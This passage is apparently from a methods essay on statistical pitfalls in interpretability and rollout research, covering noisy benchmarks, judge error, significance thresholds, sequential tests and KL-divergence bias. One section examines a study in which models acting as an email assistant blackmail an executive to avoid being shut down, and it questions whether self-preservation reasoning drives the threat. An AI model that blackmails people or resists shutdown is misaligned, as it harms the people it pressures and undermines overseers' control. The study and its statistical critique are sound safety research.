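A finding can also change because the measuring tool is unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs, by running each test five times on one fixed SAE with different random seeds. Any spread in the scores was therefore noise from the test.

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
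|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with 5 features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column is the standard deviation multiplied by 3.93, before rounding. That multiplier is the product of √2, which accounts for comparing two noisy scores, and 2.78, the 95% multiplier for a standard deviation estimated from five runs. On the last test, one SAE would have to score nearly twice as high as another for us to tell them apart from a single run of each.

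Developers usually compare SAEs that differ in one setting. Chanin trained four such variants from three random seeds each, and only 7 of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants beyond chance. Four of those seven measure how well the SAE reconstructs activations, not whether its features are meaningful. On several other metrics, a different variant scored best for each seed.

A test can also be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin built artificial activations from known features, so he could include a perfect SAE. It scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on the test of spurious correlation removal at its usual setting of 10 features. With 500 features, scores on this test and on targeted probe perturbation fell as SAEs trained for longer. He advises against using either test.

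### A judge that overcounts rare behaviour

In studies of rollouts, the measuring tool is often a language model that labels text. Suppose 2% of rollouts contain some behaviour, such as an attempt to hide an error. The judge catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other rollouts. The reported rate is then

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.018 + 0.049 = 6.7%

This is more than three times the true rate, and only 27% of the flagged rollouts contain the behaviour. With 100,000 independent rollouts, the usual 95% interval would be 6.7% ± 0.15 points, which precisely estimates how often rollouts are flagged rather than how often the behaviour occurs.

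High accuracy doesn't prevent this. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models as judges of question-answer pairs and found that they were 96.5% accurate on average. The judge in the example is right 94.9% of the time, which is less often than a judge that never flagged anything (98%).

If people label a sample by hand, they can estimate the share of real cases that the judge catches, s, and the share of other rollouts that it wrongly flags, f. Solving the equation above for the true rate gives

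true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f) = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 2%

The correction is very sensitive to f. If f were 6% instead of 5%, the same reported rate would imply a true rate of 0.8%. Suppose the hand-labelled sample contains 200 rollouts without the behaviour, and the judge flagged 10 of them. The standard error is then about 1.5 percentage points for f and about 1.8 for the corrected rate, so the 95% interval for the corrected rate runs from below zero to about 5.5%.

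Sampling flagged and unflagged rollouts separately is more efficient. Out of 10,000 rollouts, the judge flags about 670. If people check 300 of these and 700 of the rest, they should find about 81 real cases in the first group and one or two in the second. Weighting the rate of real cases in each group by that group's share of all rollouts gives 2% again. The standard error is about 0.25 percentage points, compared with 0.44 for labelling 1,000 random rollouts without using the judge. The 0.25 figure is approximate because the sample contains so few missed cases. The checked rollouts should also come from many prompts.

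Judge errors also distort comparisons. If one model shows the behaviour in 2% of rollouts and a second in 4%, the judge reports 6.7% and 8.4%, so a twofold difference shrinks to a ratio of 1.25. Errors that differ between models can also create a difference where none exists. If both models have a true rate of 2%, but the judge wrongly flags 8% of the second model's clean rollouts, perhaps because they are longer, it reports 6.7% for the first model and 9.6% for the second. Researchers therefore need hand labels for each model or condition they compare.

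### Which judge, and which prompt

Different judges make different errors, and a confidence interval based on a single judge doesn't account for those differences. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) split the variance of an average score into parts due to items, judges, prompt wordings and their combinations. On 141 responses from a safety benchmark, differences between the three judges' average ratings accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%, and prompt wording alone for less than 0.5%. Three judges are too few for exact percentages, but the judge-related share was between 68 and 83% when Messing left out any one of them. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of benchmark variance at the default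 setting.

The judge's part of the variance shrinks with more judges, not more rollouts, just as variance between prompts shrinks only with more prompts. In Messing's simulations with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of model answers, nominal 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage at 100 comparisons. At 2,000 comparisons, they contained the target value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around that judge's own average. In his safety and political-ideology data, standard errors that ignored these sources of variance were 53 to 70% too small, so the corrected intervals were two to three times as wide. Three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error on the safety benchmark by 49% at nine times the cost.

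Prompt wording has a small effect only when the prompts ask for the same thing in the same format. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), replacing a structured scoring form with a one-sentence instruction lowered one judge's agreement with the correct labels by 4.8 to 6.5 points, while changing the temperature moved it by at most 0.6 points. The size of the effect varied with the judge and the model under evaluation. On a multiple-choice benchmark, Messing found that prompts explained 2.7% of the variance after he excluded one that did not ask for a letter, which led to many cut-off answers. If he had included that prompt and counted the cut-off answers as wrong, the share would have risen to 70%.

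Averaging over judges reduces the error from picking an unusual judge, but it can't remove errors that the judges share. If the true rate is 2%, and three judges each catch 90% of the real cases and wrongly flag 5% of the clean rollouts, their average reported rate is still 6.7%.

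## What do thresholds and effect sizes mean when more rollouts are cheap?

Scientists adopted the usual significance thresholds for experiments in which every observation was expensive, so a result that passed had usually shown a fairly large difference. In work with model rollouts, new prompts and hand labels take effort, but another thousand rollouts of an existing prompt often cost very little. A researcher who can generate rollouts at will can pass almost any threshold with a difference too small to matter.

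### Where .05 comes from

In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher treated smaller p-values as stronger evidence against the null hypothesis. He suggested 1 in 20 as a convenient threshold for taking a result seriously, partly because it lies close to two standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a rule for making decisions. Under their rule, the researcher fixes an error rate in advance, rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below it, and otherwise acts as if the null hypothesis were true. With an error rate of .05, p-values of .049 and .0001 lead to the same decision. The rule limits how often researchers go wrong over many uses, but doesn't measure the strength of the evidence in any one study.

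The textbook chapter *Error control* gives an example of 200 studies, half of which test a real effect. The significance threshold is .05, and each study of a real effect has an 80% chance of detecting it (its power). On average, 80 of the 100 studies with a real effect and 5 of the 100 without one produce significant results, so about 6% of the significant findings are false.

### Any difference becomes significant eventually

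Suppose a model gives a certain answer in 50% of rollouts under one condition and 51% under another. The standard error of the difference is about √(0.5/n), where n is the number of independent rollouts per condition. The difference reaches p = .05 when it equals 1.96 standard errors, which requires n = 1.96² × 0.5 / 0.01², or about 19,200 rollouts per condition.

| Rollouts per condition | p-value | 95% interval for the difference |
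|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | .65 | −3.4 to 5.4 points |
| 19,200 | .05 | 0.0 to 2.0 points |
| 100,000 | .000008 | 0.6 to 1.4 points |

The observed difference is one point in every row. The interval shows that the last experiment measured a small difference precisely, but a reader who saw only the p-value could think the difference was large.

Ecologists who simulate ecosystems have had the same problem. *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results* (White, Rassweiler and colleagues, 2013) gives two reasons to stop using p-values to compare simulation runs. First, the researcher decides how many runs to do, and so in effect chooses the p-value. Second, the programmer gave the compared versions different settings, so the hypothesis that they behave identically is already known to be false, and a non-significant result only means there were too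 few runs.

Their main example is a simulated reef with lobsters, sea urchins and seaweed. Its developers ran the simulation 8,000 times with each of three formulas for how lobsters hunt. The results differed with p below 10⁻¹⁵, but the developers compared them by eye and concluded that the choice of formula hardly mattered. The published test statistic supports that conclusion, since an F of 67.5 with 2 and 23,997 degrees of freedom means that the choice explained about 0.6% of the variance.

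White and colleagues recommend that researchers decide beforehand how large a difference matters, then report the size of the difference they observe. They accept analysis of variance for apportioning variation among causes, as long as researchers don't report the p-values. They also accept significance tests when a simulation imitates a field study, for example to estimate how many samples the real study will need.

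Both of their objections apply to a language model that continues one fixed prompt. Deleting a sentence changes the probabilities of later tokens at least slightly, and the probability of the final answer would stay exactly the same only by coincidence. The objections are much weaker for claims about prompts in general. Prompts take work to collect, and ten of them can easily show an average effect in the wrong direction by chance. A p-value that treats each prompt as one observation still helps show whether ten prompts are enough to establish the direction.

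A researcher can also decide what difference would matter and calculate the sample size from that, as *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends for comparisons of systems. Detecting a 10-point difference between rates near 50% with 80% power takes about 390 independent rollouts per condition. Detecting a 1-point difference takes about 39,000, so a researcher can ask whether a difference that small would matter before running them.

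### Why p = .02 is weak evidence

Bogdan advises interpretability researchers not to settle for p = .02 but to collect more data and aim for p < .001, since more data are usually easy to collect in this field. He has also studied which findings in psychology replicate. He reports that among psychology studies that other teams repeated, 74% of those with a p-value of .005 or below replicated, compared with 28% of those between .005 and .05. Papers in which more than a third of the significant p-values were above .01 replicated 33% of the time, compared with 62% for other papers.

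Simple arithmetic supports the same advice. When an effect is real, a test with 80% power produces a p-value below .01 in 59% of experiments and one between .01 and .05 in 21%. When there is no effect, 4% of experiments produce a p-value between .01 and .05, so a result in that range is only about five times as likely if the effect is real. If half of the hypotheses tested in a field are true, 16% of results between .01 and .05 are false positives. If only one in ten is true, as might happen in a broad search, 63% are. For results below .001, these figures fall to 0.3% and 3%.

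The replication rates may not apply to interpretability. Psychology journals long preferred significant results, and some researchers tried several analyses until one was significant, so the 28% partly reflects those habits. The arithmetic depends only on the test's power and the share of true hypotheses, but nobody knows that share for interpretability.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues found that disabling 512 suspected attention heads lowered accuracy more than disabling 512 control heads (p = .02). With 256 heads disabled, the gap was only 3.9 points, and disabling 128 of either kind did not significantly change accuracy. If the gap at 512 heads and its variation between problems stayed the same, testing about 60 problems instead of 32 would bring the p-value to .001. The number needed is probably higher, because effects that only just pass a significance threshold tend to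 be overestimated. Extra rollouts on the same 32 problems would help less, since they can't reduce the variation between problems.

### Stopping when the result becomes significant

If there is no effect, the p-value moves up and down as data come in, and a researcher who keeps collecting data until it first drops below .05 will report a false finding. Albers (2019), in *The problem with unadjusted multiple and sequential statistical testing*, notes that with unlimited data the p-value is certain to drop below .05 at some point. Researchers who can easily generate more rollouts are closer to that situation than most scientists have ever been.

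Bogdan estimates that testing after every observation, up to 100, raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 12%. This is too low. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the rates in 1969, and Ludbrook, in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reprints some of them:

| Observations, with a test after each | False positives, yes/no outcomes | False positives, bell-curve outcomes |
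|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 24.8% |
| 50 | 17.1% | 32.0% |
| 100 | 22.7% | 37.4% |

Yes/no outcomes give fewer false positives because the first few tests can't reach significance. Five outcomes that all agree give p = .06, so it takes at least six to reach .05. Bogdan's figure is for t-tests on averages, for which the second column of rates is the closer guide. Even five tests can produce more than 12% false positives. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* cites simulations in which testing after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 observations gave up to 14.3%.

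He also suggests that a threshold of .01 at every test keeps the overall false-positive rate near 5%. This is right for yes/no outcomes, for which a simulation in Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) gives 5.6% with 100 tests. The threshold is too lenient for averages, for which Ludbrook lists .008 with only 20 tests. Albers points out that stopping early also exaggerates the effect, because the researcher stops when the gap happens to be wide.

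The simplest remedy is to plan the tests. With one test halfway and one at the end, a threshold of .029 at each keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes his calculation that the threshold for ten tests is .0107. Both thresholds are more lenient than Bonferroni's .025 and .005, because successive tests share most of their data and tend to give similar results.

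Sequential tests let the researcher check the results after every observation. Suppose we compare two conditions by taking one rollout from each and ignoring pairs with the same outcome. If the conditions don't differ, each remaining pair is equally likely to favour either. We start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.2 whenever a pair favours the condition we expect to come out higher, and multiply it by 0.8 whenever a pair favours the other. If there is no real difference, the factor averages 1, so the score's expected value stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of such a score *ever* reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20. We can therefore check the score after every pair and declare a difference when it reaches 20, while keeping the false-positive rate at or below 5%.

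If 60% of the differing pairs favour the expected condition, the score takes about 150 pairs to reach 20. A conventional one-sided test planned for 80% power needs about the same number. If 70% favour it, about 50 pairs are enough, and the researcher doesn't need to know the 70% in advance. The factors 1.2 and 0.8 come from dividing 0.6 and 0.4 by 0.5, which makes the score the likelihood ratio that Abraham Wald used in the 1940s. Wald's full procedure also has a lower limit, at which the researcher stops looking for an effect of the expected size.

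Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use the same idea to build a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each question. With a probability of at least 95%, every interval in the series contains the model's true accuracy. An ordinary 95% interval has this guarantee only at a sample size fixed in advance. They keep a separate score for every possible accuracy, and the interval contains the accuracies whose scores have not yet reached 20. They also tried to shrink the interval faster by choosing questions they predicted would be informative, but choosing at random sometimes worked better.

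Analyses that check results repeatedly still need to account for clustering. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether models understand price charts, updates its score once per episode because observations within an episode are dependent. A test of a claim about prompts in general should likewise update its score once per prompt. *CELEUS* (2026) divides the permitted error into two parts, one for the questions in a pool that the model hasn't answered yet and one for how well the pool represents other questions. Having the model answer every question in the pool would eliminate only the first source of error.

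### Cut-offs that aren't p-values

Other thresholds enter an analysis much earlier and get less attention. Bogdan and colleagues set their similarity cut-off for replacement sentences at the median, 0.8, so half of the replacements count as different in meaning by construction. Even if the model had paraphrased itself 90% of the time, half would still count as different. Macar and colleagues also use the median, but with another embedding model, so "different" may not mean the same thing in the two papers. People could judge a few hundred sentence pairs by hand to find out which similarity corresponds to a real change of meaning.

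A second cut-off comes from an experiment on hints. Macar and colleagues ran multiple-choice questions 100 times with a remark that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the remark raised the frequency of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. If the model picks that answer 30% of the time with or without the remark, the standard error of the difference is 6.5 points, so a hint with no effect passes the cut-off about 6% of the time. Among 500 questions with such hints, about 30 would pass by chance. A hint with a true effect of exactly 10 points passes only about half the time. A second set of rollouts on the selected questions would show how many of the 40 effects are genuine.

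The third cut-off determines when a model counts as having settled on an answer. Bogdan and colleagues drop the sentences after which the model gives the same answer in more than 98% of resamples, or at least 99 out of 100. If the true rate is 97%, a single position still passes 19% of the time, and at least one of ten successive positions passes 89% of the time. Cutting at the first pass will therefore end many traces too early, while requiring every later position to pass tends to end them too late. Even a model that has settled at 99% agreement fails at about a quarter of positions. The choice affects the ranking of sentence types, since late sentences with almost no importance lower the averages of the types that occur there.

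*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) addresses a similar question by using Wald's test to decide when a model's leading answer has stabilised over repeated attempts. The required evidence therefore doesn't depend on a fixed number of samples.

A cut-off often has no correct value, and then the best a researcher can do is report the result for several. The published lists from the résumé experiment allow a demonstration. They contain 80 sentence groups, each with its effect on the chance of an interview and its relative frequency for Black female and White male candidates. A group fits the suspected bias if it favours an interview and is more common for Black women, or if it counts against one and is less common for them. Someone might reasonably decide to count only groups with a substantial effect:

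| Smallest effect counted | Groups | Groups that fit | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 80 | 48 (60%) | p = .09 |
| 1 point | 62 | 39 (63%) | p = .06 |
| 1.5 points | 38 | 25 (66%) | p = .07 |
| 2 points | 23 | 17 (74%) | p = .03 |
| 3 points | 12 | 8 (67%) | p = .39 |

Only the 2-point cut-off gives a significant result, and a paper that reported that row alone would look more convincing than the data are. The whole table is more informative. The share that fits stays between 60% and 74%, so there may well be a modest tendency that doesn't depend on the cut-off. (The p-values are all somewhat too small, because groups from one résumé aren't independent.)

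Psychologists who measure reaction times have this same freedom when they decide which slow responses to discard. *The hazards of dealing with response time outliers* simulated researchers who try several rules and keep the most favourable one. Trying three rules doubled the false-positive rate, and trying six tripled it. A table of results at different cut-offs should therefore cover a range chosen beforehand and mark one value as the main analysis. It should also state how many observations remain at each value, because a result can fade at a strict cut-off only because little data remains, as probably happens in the last row above.

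### Measures of the size of an effect

Once a researcher has decided to report a size, there are several ways to express it, and they can rank the same effects differently. Take a sentence that raises the success rate by 10 points, from three different starting rates:

| Success rate without and with the sentence | Difference | KL divergence | Correlation | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
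| 50% and 60% | 10 points | 0.020 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1% and 11% | 10 points | 0.081 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| 89% and 99% | 10 points | 0.169 | 0.21 | 0.43 |

The standardised difference divides the gap by the standard deviation of single outcomes. Both it and the correlation double near the extremes because outcomes vary less there. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence increases eightfold from the first row to the last, because it grows sharply when an outcome common in one condition is rare in the other. KL divergence suits questions with many possible answers, where no single difference describes the change, but it is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a sentence helped or hurt. For yes/no outcomes, the plain difference is easier to interpret if the paper also gives the two rates.

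Standardised differences need particular care with language models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that models often give less varied responses than people do, which makes results more statistically significant without making them more important. If a change of wording moves a rating by 0.2 points, the standardised difference is 0.2 (conventionally small) when ratings have a standard deviation of 1, but 0.8 (conventionally large) when it is 0.25. Lowering the sampling temperature could produce the same increase by making the ratings less varied.

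Averaging can inflate a correlation in a similar way. Bogdan imagines 40 schools with 100 pupils each, where each school serves all its pupils the same lunch and researchers vary the calories between schools. The correlation between calories and exam results might be 0.05 across the 4,000 pupils and 0.20 across the 40 school averages. An extra 100 calories has the same effect on an average pupil in both analyses. The correlation rises because averaging removes most of the variation between pupils that has nothing to do with lunch.

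The size of the increase depends on the intraclass correlation ρ and the number of pupils per school, m. The variance of the school averages is ρ + (1−ρ)/m times the variance among pupils, and averaging divides the correlation by the square root of that factor. A fourfold increase with 100 pupils per school requires a ρ of about 0.05. With the same ρ, averages over 10 pupils would give a correlation of 0.13.

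The larger correlation is also weaker evidence, since 0.20 over 40 schools gives p = .22, while 0.05 over 4,000 supposedly independent pupils gives p = .002. Only the calculation over schools is valid, because the researchers assigned lunches to whole schools. In interpretability, prompts take the place of schools and rollouts the place of pupils, and a correlation over prompt averages likewise rises with the number of rollouts per prompt. Two studies can therefore report very different correlations for the same relationship if one averaged over 10 rollouts per prompt and the other over 1,000. A slope, such as "each additional planning sentence goes with a 2-point higher success rate", doesn't have this problem.

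The same reasoning applies to probes. Bogdan suggests that moderate accuracy from a single token or sentence can be more impressive than high accuracy from activations averaged over a whole response.

### Why estimated KL divergences are too high

Noise alone pushes estimated KL divergences above zero, and researchers can calculate this bias for any number of outcomes. If we estimate an outcome's probability p from n rollouts, then for a curved function f, the estimate of f(p) is too high on average by about f″(p) × p(1−p)/(2n), where f″ is the second derivative. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) uses this approximation as the first step in correcting such estimates.

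Write p_i for the probabilities of k outcomes without the sentence, estimated from n rollouts, and q_i for those with it, estimated from m rollouts. The divergence is the sum of p_i ln p_i − p_i ln q_i. The second derivative of p ln p is 1/p, so the first part is too high by (1−p_i)/2n for each outcome. Because the probabilities add up to 1, this comes to (k−1)/2n over all outcomes. The second derivative of −p ln q with respect to q is p/q². If the sentence has no effect, so that q_i = p_i, the same steps give (k−1)/2m. Together,

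bias ≈ (k−1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m)

With 100 rollouts on each side, the bias is 0.01 for two outcomes and 0.05 for six. The approximation assumes every outcome occurs at least several times. If an outcome appears without the sentence but never with it, the estimate is infinite. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) analyses the common fix of adding a small constant to the counts, which keeps the estimate finite but introduces its own bias.

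Researchers can measure the bias directly. They pool the rollouts from both conditions, split them at random into groups of the original sizes and recalculate the divergence. The average over many random splits is the divergence expected for a sentence with no effect, and they can subtract it from the divergence between the original groups.

### Does self-preservation drive blackmail?

This bias matters for a striking finding in *Thought Branches*. Macar and colleagues used a known test scenario in which a model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from company emails that an executive is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 pm. Some models threaten to expose the affair. They often state in their reasoning that they must survive, which looks like their motive for the threat.

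To test that, the team collected 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four open models and resampled every trace 100 times at each sentence. A language model sorted the final responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and labelled the sentences by type. Because a removed idea often reappears later in a rollout, the team used only the rollouts in which nothing similar to the removed sentence appeared again. They calculated the KL divergence between the outcome distributions of these rollouts and of rollouts that kept the sentence.

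Self-preservation statements scored about 0.001 to 0.003, and planning sentences scored higher. Self-preservation was also the easiest idea to remove, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds of resampling. Macar and colleagues suggest that these statements are rationalisations and that the blackmail comes from noticing the leverage and making a plan.

Taken at face value, the scores of 0.001 to 0.003 are tiny, corresponding to a shift of about 2 to 4 percentage points if the chance of blackmail is near one half. But they are smaller than the bias that 100 rollouts a side should produce, which is 0.01 for two outcomes and 0.05 for six. Reducing the bias to the size of the scores would take roughly 330 to 1,000 rollouts a side with two outcomes, or 1,700 to 5,000 with six. The paper gives the formula for the divergence but doesn't state how the team handled outcomes that never occurred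 or whether they corrected for bias.

There are at least two innocent explanations. Repeated resampling may have supplied more than 100 rollouts for some sentences. Or nearly all continuations at those positions may have ended in the same category, so two samples would look alike regardless of the sentence. The second explanation would weaken the finding, because the sentence would have had little chance to change the outcome.

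The bias also affects the comparison between sentence types. It is larger when fewer rollouts qualify, and fewer qualify when an idea is hard to remove. Suppose 80 rollouts qualify for a self-preservation statement and 10 for a plan, each compared with 100 rollouts that kept the sentence. With two outcomes and no real effect, the expected score is 0.011 for self-preservation and 0.055 for the plan. Bias alone would therefore rank plans above self-preservation, as in the published result. Using equal numbers of rollouts for every type, or subtracting the score obtained from random splits, would show how much of the gap is real.

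In a second experiment, which doesn't depend on KL divergence, the team inserted self-preservation statements into traces and found almost no change in the blackmail rate. When they inserted doubts or ethical concerns that the model itself had produced at that point, the rate sometimes fell by as much as 100%, so the method can detect an effect. This is better evidence, but all the traces originally led to blackmail, so wherever the rate was already high, another self-preservation statement could not raise it much.

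In its discussion, the paper calls the result a null finding, says that it isn't definitive, and notes that a model's text may not match what happens inside it. The method also leaves part of the motive in place. It removes a statement and its later repetitions, but keeps any earlier statement about survival, as well as the prompt, which tells Alex to consider what the situation implies for its ability to pursue its goals. All 80 traces come from this one scenario.

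An ordinary significance test can't provide evidence that there is no effect. Dennis et al. explain that its false-positive rate stays the same at any sample size, which makes it unclear what would count as support for the null hypothesis. A non-significant result could mean that the effect is negligible or that the experiment was too small to detect it.

In an equivalence test, the researcher first names the smallest effect that would matter, say 5 percentage points in the blackmail rate. The null hypothesis is that the true effect is at least that large in either direction, rather than zero. Two one-sided tests, one for each direction, must both reject it at the 5% level, which happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5 points. The researcher can then conclude that any effect is smaller than 5 points, which is what a reader wants to know about self-preservation.

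If the blackmail rate is around 60%, an experiment with 100 rollouts per condition has a 90% interval of about ±11 points for the difference between the two rates, so it can't establish equivalence within 5 points even if the observed rates are identical. It would take about 1,650 rollouts per condition to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the true rates are equal. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026), which uses equivalence tests to check whether models reproduce effects found in people, suggests a margin of 0.01 for responses between 0 and 1. For the blackmail rate, that margin would require about 41,000 rollouts per condition. The right margin depends on what someone plans to do with the result, and the researcher should choose it before seeing the data.

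Those numbers apply to a single position in one trace. For a claim about a model's traces in this scenario, each trace should contribute one number, its average change in the blackmail rate when self-preservation statements disappear. If 20 traces had an average change of 1 point and a standard deviation of 8, the 90% interval would run from −2.1 to 4.1, and the average effect would count as smaller than 5 points. Running more rollouts per trace makes each trace's number more precise.

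Effects that cancel can still produce an average near zero, for instance if the statements encourage blackmail in some traces and discourage it in others. To check for this, the researcher can split each trace's rollouts in half, estimate the effect in each half and multiply the two estimates. Because the errors in the halves are independent, they average out, and the mean product over many traces estimates the average squared effect without the upward bias of the KL divergence. A mean product of 25 would indicate typical effects of about 5 points in either direction.

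## Which methods carry over from other empirical sciences?

Researchers in survey statistics, genetics and medicine used clustered standard errors, permutation tests and equivalence tests long before anyone applied them to language models. The mistakes of other sciences are also worth studying. In brain imaging, ecology and reinforcement learning, critics identified an error common in their field's published work, then argued with their colleagues about how much it mattered. Anyone who pools rollouts can make the same errors, though some of the remedies are easier to apply to a neural network than to a brain or a lake.

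### A correction that failed

The dead salmon scan showed that researchers can get false positives when they don't correct for multiple comparisons. Seven years later, another study showed that a standard correction can fail too. In many brain-imaging studies, researchers keep every voxel whose p-value falls below a cut-off, join neighbouring survivors into patches, and test whether a patch is larger than chance would produce. This test requires an assumption about how strongly signals at nearby points resemble each other.

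*Cluster failure* (2016), by Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson, tested this assumption with 3 million random group analyses. It analysed scans of people at rest as if they had been doing a task, so any effect it found was false. According to Nichols's summary in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), a voxel cut-off of .01 produced at least one false patch in 50% or more of the analyses, when the intended rate was 5%. With a cut-off of .001, the rate was much lower but usually still above 5%. A permutation method was accurate except in some tests on a single group.

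The original wording implied that the problem affected about 40,000 publications. Nichols estimated that about 3,500 had used the lenient cut-off and about 13,000 had made no correction. He also pointed out that strong effects would probably survive a better analysis.

Interpretability researchers can copy this check directly. They take rollouts from a single condition, assign the prompts at random to two fake conditions, run the complete analysis and record whether the difference is significant. After many repetitions, about 5% of the fake comparisons should be significant at the .05 level. If 30% are, the p-values for the real comparison are too small.

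### Choosing and measuring on the same data

In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) examined 55 articles with 274 significant correlations between brain activity and traits such as anxiety. Some correlations were as high as .96, which seemed impossible because noise in either measurement lowers a correlation:

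observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability is the correlation between two measurements of the same thing. Vul and colleagues put it at about .8 for personality scales and .7 for brain scans, so even a perfect relationship should appear as a correlation just under .75. They asked the researchers who wrote the articles how they had chosen their voxels. Of the 53 who answered, 28 had picked voxels because they correlated with the trait, and had then reported the correlation from the same data.

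Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. The significance cutoffs support his explanation. With 13 people, a correlation must be at least .80 to reach p < .001, so every voxel that passes will have a very large correlation, whereas .23 is enough with 200 people. Estimating the correlations on fresh data would remove the inflation in either case, and a larger first sample would keep it small from the start.

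Rollout studies can have this problem even when they include a very large number of rollouts. If someone screens thousands of features against an outcome that varies between ten problems, only correlations above .87 reach p < .001, however many rollouts each problem has, so every feature that passes will look like an excellent predictor.

The reliability formula can also make a weak correlation look stronger. In *Thought Anchors*, importance scores from resampling had an average correlation of only 0.22 with scores from receiver heads. If the reliabilities were, for example, 0.5 and 0.9, the correlation without noise would be about 0.33. Researchers can estimate the reliability of a resampling score by calculating the score separately from two halves of the rollouts and comparing the results.

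### Eight bags of leaves

Pseudoreplication is ecologists' term for the mistake of counting dependent observations as independent. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) explains it with bags of maple leaves. Suppose we want to know whether leaves rot faster at a depth of one metre than at ten. We put eight bags at a single spot at each depth, and after a month we find a significant difference in decay. The test is valid evidence that the two spots differ, but it isn't evidence about depth, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much.

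Rollouts of one prompt are like bags at one spot. The comparison also extends one level further than the prompts:

| In the lake study | In a rollout study | What more of them helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Bags at one spot | Rollouts of one prompt | What happens at that spot, or on that prompt |
| Spots in one lake | Prompts for one model | What happens in that lake, or in that model |
| Lakes | Separately trained networks | What happens in lakes, or in networks trained that way |

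Hurlbert found pseudoreplication in 27% of 176 field experiments, or 48% of those that used statistical tests. Heffner, Butler and Reilly repeated the survey on 119 later papers in *Pseudoreplication Revisited* (1996). They first found pseudoreplication in 29% of the papers, but the figure fell to 12% after they wrote to the papers' authors, partly because some papers had described their designs unclearly or left out the degrees of freedom. A rollout study can avoid this ambiguity by stating how many prompts, rollouts and networks went into each test.

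Heffner and colleagues also describe a subtler case, a study of how diet affects breeding in twenty rodents kept in separate cages. If the cages share a room, the rodents may not be independent observations, because females that come into season can bring others into season by scent. Rollouts can influence each other too, for instance when several agents edit the same files. Each shared environment then counts as one observation.

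### Five training runs

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful actions. The outcome depends partly on the random seed, a number that fixes the chance events in training, such as the network's initial weights. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the group averages differed with p = .0016. A random split should produce a difference that large only about once in 600 tries, so the example shows how much two averages of five runs can differ by chance, but not how often they do. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer. With five runs per algorithm, a t-test has 80% power only if the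 true difference is at least about two standard deviations.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured the problem on a larger scale by training five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. Most published results for these games came from three or five runs, but estimating an algorithm's median score across the games precisely takes closer to 50 to 100. One algorithm that had looked worse than another in the published figures was probably better. A third appeared to beat an older algorithm because it was scored on its maximum score instead of its final one.

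Because 100 runs of a large model are too expensive, Agarwal and colleagues recommend statistics suited to a small number of runs. They use the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all scores and varies less than the median, and they report confidence intervals instead of significance tests. They compute the intervals by resampling the runs within each game, so the intervals apply to new training runs on the *same* games. Interpretability studies usually have the opposite limitation, with many prompts but only one training run.

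### What is different about a neural network

Interpretability researchers can restart a model from any sentence and run it a thousand times, whereas neuroscientists can't return a brain to an earlier state. Interventions are also exact, since setting an activation to zero changes only that activation and whatever the network computes from it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that a network's activations and output are deterministic for a fixed input and a fixed intervention, so chance enters only through the choice of inputs and interventions. In a rollout, it also enters through token sampling. Neuroscientists have to repeat each stimulus because the brain's response varies, but repeating the same pass through a network adds no information.

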